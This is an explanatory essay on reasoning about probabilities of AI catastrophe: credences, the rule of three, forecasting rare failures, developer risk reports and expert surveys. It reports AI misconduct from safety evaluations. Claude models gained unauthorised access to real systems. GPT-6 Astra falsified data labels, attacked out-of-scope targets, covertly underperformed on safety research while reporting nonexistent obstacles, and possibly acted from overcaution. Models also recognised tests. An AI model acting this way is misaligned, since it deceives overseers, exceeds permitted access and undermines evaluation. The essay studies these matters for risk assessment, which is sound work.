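titotal thinks that the arithmetic mean can also mislead, and illustrates this with a cosmologist. A journalist asks the cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He says he has no idea. When the journalist presses him, he says that the risk is at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but that he doesn't know its order of magnitude. He therefore gives a credence of 1% to its being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% to its being between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a final 1% for a risk between 10% and 100%.

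The next headline says that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. The cosmologist protests that his median was 10⁻⁵⁰. But the journalist has averaged correctly. If the credence is spread evenly over orders of magnitude from a lower limit a up to 1, the mean is almost exactly

1 / ln(1/a)

For a = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this is 1/230, or 0.43%. About nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% of his credence that he gives to risks of at least 10%.

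The cosmologist then gets access to a device that would permanently prevent a shutdown but has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the universe. On his own figures he should use it, because it would replace a risk of 0.43% with one of 0.1%. titotal would refuse, and worries that averaging favours dangers that nobody can disprove. By this method, the shutdown of a simulation is a far greater threat than a large asteroid, which astronomers can study.

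Several commenters blamed the cosmologist's prior, the credences he started with. One, harfe, sided with the journalist and suspected that the cosmologist did not really believe there was a 1% probability that the risk was above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that the numbers might not hold up under scrutiny, but he also thought the headline should have been that an expert sees a 1% chance of living in a high-risk world. The sensible response to that headline would be to investigate whether the 1% is right, which is again a question of the value of information.

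Will Howard observed that the cosmologist's prior is much less humble than it looks, because the result depends heavily on an arbitrary lower limit.

| Lowest risk considered | Overall credence in shutdown | Should he use the device? |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 23 | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 230 | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 2,300 | No |

A standard statistical prior for an unknown probability would give 50%, which is no better. Howard suggests starting with how credible such claims usually are. Most things that could conceivably be true are false, and nobody assigns a probability of 1 in 230 to the idea that the universe rides on the back of a giant turtle. The simulation hypothesis deserves more credence because there is an argument for it. The hard part for the cosmologist is deciding how much more, and Howard admits he doesn't know how to turn such an argument into a number.

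## What safety tests measure and what they leave open

An AI developer can run a model thousands of times and count the harmful results. Such a test, called an evaluation, measures how often a fixed model behaves in a certain way in a defined set-up. Because the model and the set-up are fixed, the measured frequency is close to a chance. A risk report, in which a developer explains how dangerous it considers its models, is about what happens in deployment, when people use the models. Even if a model did no harm in 3,000 test runs, that count can't settle whether it will cause a catastrophe in deployment.

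### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets through n test runs without a failure. Its chance of failure per run, p, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

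p ≈ 3/n

When tests find no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about three divided by the number of runs. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures, and the tests have not ruled this out. Lowering that figure to one would take three million runs without a failure.

Forecasting failures from these test results requires a prior. After 3,000 runs without a failure, someone who began with a uniform prior would, by Laplace's rule, have a credence of 1/3,002 in a failure on the next run and expect about 333 failures in a million uses. They would also have a credence of 95% that p, the chance of failure on each run, is below 0.1%. Without a prior, the 95% attached to the 0.1% limit describes only the method, which sets limits too low at most 5% of the time.

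The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 0.2%. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

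Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance of a break-in during ordinary use, because all four incidents happened in tests from one supplier. The instructions for those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each request by measuring how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, even when the answer it actually gives is safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that a small test would miss. Most requests carry very little risk, so the danger in a large deployment comes mainly from the few worst ones. Jones and colleagues found that the risk of the worst requests grows in a regular way as the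 number of requests increases.

In an example with invented figures, a tester has 1,000 requests and can measure the first two rows of this table.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst request | Negative logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 |

The value in the last column halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the tester can fill in the other two rows without sending 100,000 requests. The actual method takes logarithms twice, then fits a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

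Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with computer-generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests that forecast the single worst request, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method fits a line to only ten requests, and Jones and colleagues warn that the result can depend on which requests happen to be in the test.

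They also assume that requests in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Data from a limited early release can help make this true, but users may later change what they ask for. The rule of three depends on the same assumption.

### When tests differ from deployment

Now suppose the developer has a credence of 5% that the tests do not represent deployment, and thinks that the chance of failure per use would be 1% in that case. With the uniform prior from before, the expected number of failures in a million uses is

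1,000,000 × [0.95 × 1/(n + 2) + 0.05 × 0.01]

| Clean test runs | Expected failures from the first term | Expected failures from the second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 316 | 500 | 816 |
| 30,000 | 32 | 500 | 532 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 500 | 503 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.3 | 500 | 500 |

Running the same test more times removes almost all of the first term but doesn't reduce the second. The developer could reduce the second with other evidence, such as tests built from real tasks or records of how the model behaves in use.

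A clean record can even make the developer more doubtful about the tests. Suppose a model that recognises tests would certainly pass them all, while a model that doesn't would have a 50% chance of a clean record. After a clean record, the developer's credence that the model recognises tests should rise from 5% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9.5%

A long clean record in one test set-up can reveal little about a model's behaviour in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. It falsified none in 20,000 other runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the rule of three, the upper limit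 on the falsification rate in the second version is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate that Apollo measured in the first. Even a million runs of the second version alone might not have revealed the problem.

### One model, many rates

OpenAI's document also compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several other set-ups.

| Set-up and behaviour counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
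| Simulated versions of OpenAI staff's coding tasks: serious misbehaviour | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Office software with ambiguous instructions: unintended harmful outcomes | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Work tasks with a barrier in the way: attempts to get past it | 19% | 64% |
| Very hard hacking problems with a forbidden target nearby: attacks on it | 0% | 55.4% |

Astra's rates range from zero to 19%, so it has no single rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI deliberately made most of these tests difficult and warns against reading the results as rates for ordinary use. It also warns that the zero in the last row doesn't show that Astra would stay within limits elsewhere.

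The result of a safety test can depend heavily on its set-up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Which rate is relevant to deployment depends on how carefully users write their instructions, which neither test measures.

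The coding simulation comes closest to deployment, at least within OpenAI. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had Astra redo the last step of each, and used another AI system to imitate the responses of the software tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73. Neither was flagged for the worst category, actions that form part of a broader hostile plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is about 1 in 18,000 tasks, so a million tasks could still include about 55 of them.

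OpenAI acknowledges that even this simulation differs from real use. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is better evidence for the difference between the models than for either model's rate of serious flags, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

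In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of the runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has a similar concern about its own models, which it thinks may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

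### Rates that leave the real question open

Even a carefully measured rate may not show why a model behaves as it does. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers using Astra for safety research noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

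*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The tasks in each pair differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Graders scored the results against a hidden checklist. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

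OpenAI then left out different groups of runs to see what might explain the gap of six percentage points.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also runs where the reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs where the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row shows poor work and ethical doubt occurring together, but some other feature of those runs could have caused both. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during one stage of training, and OpenAI did not establish why. Its simplest hypothesis is that Astra is too cautious, and adding an instruction to be careful did widen the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that did not appear in Astra's written reasoning.

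For forecasting, the reason for the gap matters more than its exact size. An overcautious model might do good work on safety research that involves nothing dangerous. A model with the goal of avoiding human control might do its worst work on the research most likely to restrain it. Either could produce 10% and 16% on these tasks. In its own earlier tests, the AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research, which is another reason not to assume that a zero from one set-up would hold in all of them.

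In one of Lohn's examples, evidence suggests that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but that leaves open when a model would begin to deceive people and how society would respond. If someone's credence that a model will begin is 1%, their credence that it will begin and continue is 0.85%. If the first figure is 50%, the second is 42.5%. Measuring the 85% more precisely would barely narrow the range between 0.85% and 42.5%.

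Lohn's other example is an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The simulations involved two opposing powers, as in the years around 1960. The 95% figure doesn't indicate how a crisis among today's many powers would develop or how much leaders would defer to an AI system's advice.

### What developers mean by "very low risk"

In a February 2026 report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It had used nearly the same words about its 2025 models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as a million uses or a year. This phrase has none, so it is best read as a credence without a number.

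A change later in 2026 supports this reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it made the change because it was more uncertain after the hacking incidents. It had not measured a higher rate of catastrophe, because there was no such rate to measure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains several kinds of statement. Its claim that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" must express a credence, because the models it covers already exist and either have this flaw or don't. Four supporting claims use weaker words, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far their evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat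 unlikely" means 35%, and each figure comes from separate evidence that someone weighs from a starting credence of 50%. The combined odds are then

(20/80)² × (35/65)² = 0.018

which gives a credence of about 1.8%. If all four claims relied on the same few tests, the combined credence could be as high as 20% or so.

Anthropic also describes the expected harm from some other kinds of misalignment as "low". Expected harm depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so this is neither a rate nor a credence in one event. A 10% credence in small losses and a tiny credence in a huge loss could both count as low expected harm.

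OpenAI states its main conclusions about dangerous abilities as levels. It classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, based on what the model can do with the right tools and access. In November it classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These levels determine which safeguards OpenAI applies, but they are not estimates of how likely anyone is to come to harm.

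METR, which reviews developers' arguments from outside, also states its conclusions mostly in words. METR (2026) agreed with the "very low but not negligible" verdict on Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement was therefore a credence based on that record of use as well as on Anthropic's tests.

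A reviewer can also judge an argument without giving a different estimate of the risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim of very low catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. Ord and colleagues drew the same distinction, between the probability an argument gives and the probability that the argument is sound.

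| Statement in 2026 | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible" | A credence without a number |
| Anthropic: expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Neither a rate nor a credence alone |
| OpenAI: 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | A rate in a defined set-up |
| OpenAI: Astra reaches the "Critical" level for hacking | A classification of ability |
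| METR: Anthropic's case does not support its conclusion | A judgement of an argument |

An outside reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer has separate information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the report's reasoning but not the tests behind it. METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research.

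### Failure rates and the probability of perfection

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Confidence in a safety case is a credence that its main conclusion is true. If the conclusion depends on eight claims and an assessor has a 2% doubt about each, the total doubt is at most 16%, however the claims are related. Small doubts about individual claims can add up to substantial doubt about the conclusion, which is a reason to state each one in numbers.

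The earlier formula for aircraft software separated the credence that the software has no dangerous fault from the rate at which faulty software fails. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, who study software reliability, call such a credence a system's probability of perfection. A system is perfect in this sense if it never fails in the specified way, even if it is slow or useless.

Test runs without a failure can show that failures are rare but not that they are impossible, because the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the failure rate is always above zero. A mathematical proof or a thorough inspection of a simple program can justify a high probability that the program is perfect, although the proof may contain a mistake or leave out something that matters.

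Littlewood and Rushby showed how to combine the two quantities in a system with two layers of protection. Suppose a company lets an AI model make payments, and a short separate program blocks any payment above $10,000. Tests indicate that the model attempts a forbidden payment in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. Engineers have a credence of 99% that the blocking program is perfect. The probability that a forbidden payment goes through on a given task is then at most

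0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If the program is perfect, no forbidden payment goes through. If it isn't, the calculation makes the cautious assumption that it fails every time the model does.

Multiplying two failure rates would be more dangerous. If tests showed that the program let through 1 in 1,000 forbidden payments, the company might claim a combined rate of one in a million. That would be right only if the payments the model attempts are no harder to block than the ones in the tests. But an unusual currency might confuse both the model and the program. The calculation with the probability of perfection doesn't require the two to fail independently, but the engineers do need good grounds for their 99%.

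Nobody has a comparable reason to call a large AI model perfect, and most current models have already misbehaved in some way in tests. The method is therefore more useful for the simple parts around a model than for the model itself.

### From test scores to harm

In December 2025, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI proposed in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers calculate the risk of harm instead of stopping at test results. Analysts would first build scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to a harm. They would then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the harm would be, taking account of how the steps depend on one another.

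Touzet and colleagues found that published risk estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly measured what models can do. They regard these scores as inputs to a risk model, not as measures of risk. They say safety cases don't measure risk either, because a safety case doesn't aim to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model solves 60% of the problems in a hacking test and its predecessor solved 30%. That doesn't mean the risk has doubled. If 1,000 criminal groups attempt a certain attack each year, access to the new model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, and a successful attack causes $5 million of damage, the expected extra damage is

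1,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $5 million = $50 million a year

In this calculation, the test score helps an analyst estimate only the change from 2% to 3%. The number of groups and the damage from an attack come from outside the test. Even with the same score, there could be no extra damage if companies used the new model to repair their software first.

Where data are missing, Touzet and colleagues propose that experts supply the numbers under a careful procedure that also tests how accurate the experts usually are. The output would then be a credence, however many simulations the analysts ran. It would still be useful, because readers could see which steps rest on data and which on judgement, and could change the judgements.

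They also found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against some unacceptable events. They want AI developers to do the same, but acknowledge that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees. They therefore call for research on provably safe AI systems.

### What a risk threshold should apply to

Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with preset limits. A regulator would have to specify which statistic the limit applies to. In the earlier reactor example, the median was 10 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, the mean was 66 and the 95th percentile was 100. With a limit of 50, the reactor would pass on its median but fail on its mean and 95th percentile.

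The mean is the right number if the aim is to limit expected harm. A regulator who wants protection against being badly wrong could add a limit on the 95th percentile.

A limit on a test result is easier to enforce than a limit on overall credence, because another laboratory can repeat the test. But a developer could meet it by training a model to do well on that test without reducing the risk in deployment. A limit on overall credence applies to the risk people care about, but the developer has a stake in the estimate and no one can check it by counting. It seems best to use test results as minimum requirements and to apply the main limit to an overall credence that independent experts have examined.

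Suppose the regulator will accept a credence of at most 1 in 10,000 that a model causes a catastrophe in its first year of use. The developer has excellent test results, but also a credence of 5% that the tests don't represent deployment, in which case it puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. That possibility alone contributes

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. More runs of the same test can't bring it down. The developer would have to reduce the 5% to below 1% with more realistic evidence, or add safeguards that reduce the 1% to below 0.2%, or some combination of the two. The limit must also cover a stated period and all uses of the model, because a limit of one in a million per use would allow about 1,000 expected failures in a billion uses.

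It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold for an ability. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher test score would have triggered its separate threshold for biological weapons.

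A company that waits until it is sure a model has crossed a threshold will usually act too late for the threshold to serve as a warning. It could instead decide in advance how much credence in a crossing is enough to act on, by comparing the cost of extra safeguards with the loss they would prevent, as the operator did to arrive at 6%.

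## Asking forecasters for each quantity

A regulator who wants to set a limit on overall credence has to ask somebody for that credence, and the answer depends heavily on the question. Most surveys of AI risk have asked for one overall credence. Some have asked for the risk in a stated scenario, and a few for a number easily mistaken for a probability of the event.

### Surveys from 2022 to 2024

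The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. Forecasters estimated how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100, which is an overall credence in a clearly defined event. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the Institute, gives medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts on AI. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

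After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%. Without it, the same people's median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%. The ratio of the second figure to the first, 22.5%, can't be read as their credence in AGI by 2070, because the two figures cover different causes of extinction and the medians of a group need not fit together as one person's credences should.

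In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". No participant saw more than one version.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
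| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions ask for an overall credence. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the median in the second row should not be higher than the median in the first, but it is twice as high. The medians for these two versions were also 5% and 10% in the group's 2022 survey, so the difference is probably not due to which respondents saw which version. It may arise because naming a cause makes it easier to imagine.

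Another question in the survey asked participants to assume that AI would one day reach a high, human-like level and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, so their answers are credences conditional on the technology. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was 9%. Assuming that the technology exists should, if anything, raise the estimate, but 9% is lower than every mean in the table. Perhaps participants gave the worst outcome a lower probability when they also had to assign probabilities to the others.

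Wording had a far larger effect in a related study, where it changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. Their estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. It asked each for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, which is again an overall credence. The sceptics began with a median of 0.10% and the concerned group with 25%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

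A single overall credence does not show where these two groups disagreed. Both were confident that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. When the Institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

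Some surveys ask about facts that are already fixed. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". The median was 1% and the mean about 12%. Since AI systems either had subjective experience in 2024 or didn't, these figures can only be credences.

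Dreksler and colleagues also asked about the future in two ways. They asked some researchers for the probability by 2100, and the median answer was 70%. They asked others for the year in which the probability would reach 90%, and the median answer was also 2100. The second group could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early.

### Surveys since 2025

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For each kind, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts answered once assuming that nobody would add safety measures specific to AI, and once assuming that people would adopt practical ones.

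These are credences conditional on a policy. Under the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and it reached 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. Under the second, it was above 10% for five risks. These figures do not contradict the tournament's, because a $100 billion loss is a very different event from extinction. Saeri and colleagues clearly label these as credences by saying that their numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

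The nearest thing to a two-level estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, panellists gave the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians.

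| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A two-level estimate would also need each expert's credence in each scenario. In 2025 the Institute had asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress, but the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best description. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. An expected share of votes can differ from the probability of a scenario, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

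LEAP's question about AGI has a similar complication. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The experts' median was 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A vote gives the question an answer that anyone can check, but the panel may vote wrongly. Take a forecaster with a credence of 70% in AGI by 2100, who thinks the panel would recognise it with a probability of 90% and would wrongly announce it with a probability of 10%. This forecaster should answer

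0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

The median date for the vote, if it happens, was 2050, 24 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions limited evidence that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when someone asks them.

Adding a few words about policy to a question can also change which quantity forecasters estimate. Organisers of a public event at Harvard reused the first AI Impacts question but added the assumption that AI development would be "unimpeded", which makes the answer conditional on nobody slowing AI down. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had advanced since 2023,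 so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the added assumption.

### How to score a credence

The usual way to check a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to what AI achieved in July 2025, gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave 8.6%. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* As forecasts of a yes-or-no event, they would score

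Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are poor, but the experts' is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster has a credence of p and reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

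The formula contains only the overall credence, so the operators of machines A and B should both report 10%. To score their beliefs about how the machines fail, someone would have to ask another question, such as how likely the next two runs are to both fail. Machine A's operator should then report 1%, because its part breaks independently on each run, and machine B's operator should report 10%, because its design is either sound or certain to fail.

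One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an unlikely event may happen even if the forecast was reasonable. Calibration is a test over many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events they call 10% likely happen, about 20% of those they call 20% likely happen, and so on. The test needs many questions because chance still affects the results. If 100 independent events each had a 10% chance, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from 4 to 16 of them to happen.

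Good calibration is also not enough. If half of all events in a contest happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who correctly sorts the events into groups with chances of 90% and 10% is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09. Some questions are harder than others, so the forecasting site GJ Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

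None of this helps with a single forecast of extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave 0.1% scores 0.000001 and one who gave 25% scores 0.0625, where lower is better. But survival would be weak evidence that the first forecaster had judged the risk better, because it is only about 1.3 times as probable on the first forecast as on the second (0.999 divided by 0.75). If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to work out the scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, accepts that they suit existential risk badly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements.

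### Predicting other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this. Forecasters with strong records are divided into two groups, and each person is rewarded for coming close to the other group's median forecast, so nobody has to wait for the event. In a randomised experiment with questions whose answers later became known, people rewarded this way were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a third group that had neither reward.

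The method can also reward a shared mistake. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Karger and colleagues show that only 500 million is stable if everyone expects all careful forecasters to reach the same answer and knows that at least one person will do the modelling.

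That last condition is doubtful for AI risk, as the 2023 collaboration showed. A forecaster may also discard useful evidence that the other group is unlikely to know about. Karger and colleagues address this second problem with large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% probability of finding the evidence, the probability that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

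In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk.

| AI extinction by 2100 | Median of the whole group | Median of the best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.24% |

The last figure comes from just five people. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but no better at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have done well because they knew their colleagues. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The most worried people may still be right about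 AI, since their mistake was about other people's opinions.

The mathematics result shows the difference between agreement and accuracy. Someone who predicted the superforecasters' answer exactly would have said 2.3%, earning a perfect score for agreement but a Brier score of 0.955.

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle whether superforecasters or experts are right about extinction. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, although on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

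### Asking one forecaster for both levels

An interviewer can get a two-level estimate from a forecaster in about an hour. Here is how it might go with an invented forecaster called Ruth.

The interviewer first defines the event and the period: AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, within a five-year period before the end of 2050. The interviewer then asks Ruth to assume a policy in which governments keep their present laws on AI and add no new ones.

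Ruth should take the policy as given, not as evidence of how severe the danger is. For the same reason, when Karger and colleagues asked about COVID-19 policies, they told forecasters to imagine that each policy started immediately, with everything else unchanged.

Before going into detail, the interviewer asks for a direct answer, so that the later questions can't influence it. Ruth says 3%.

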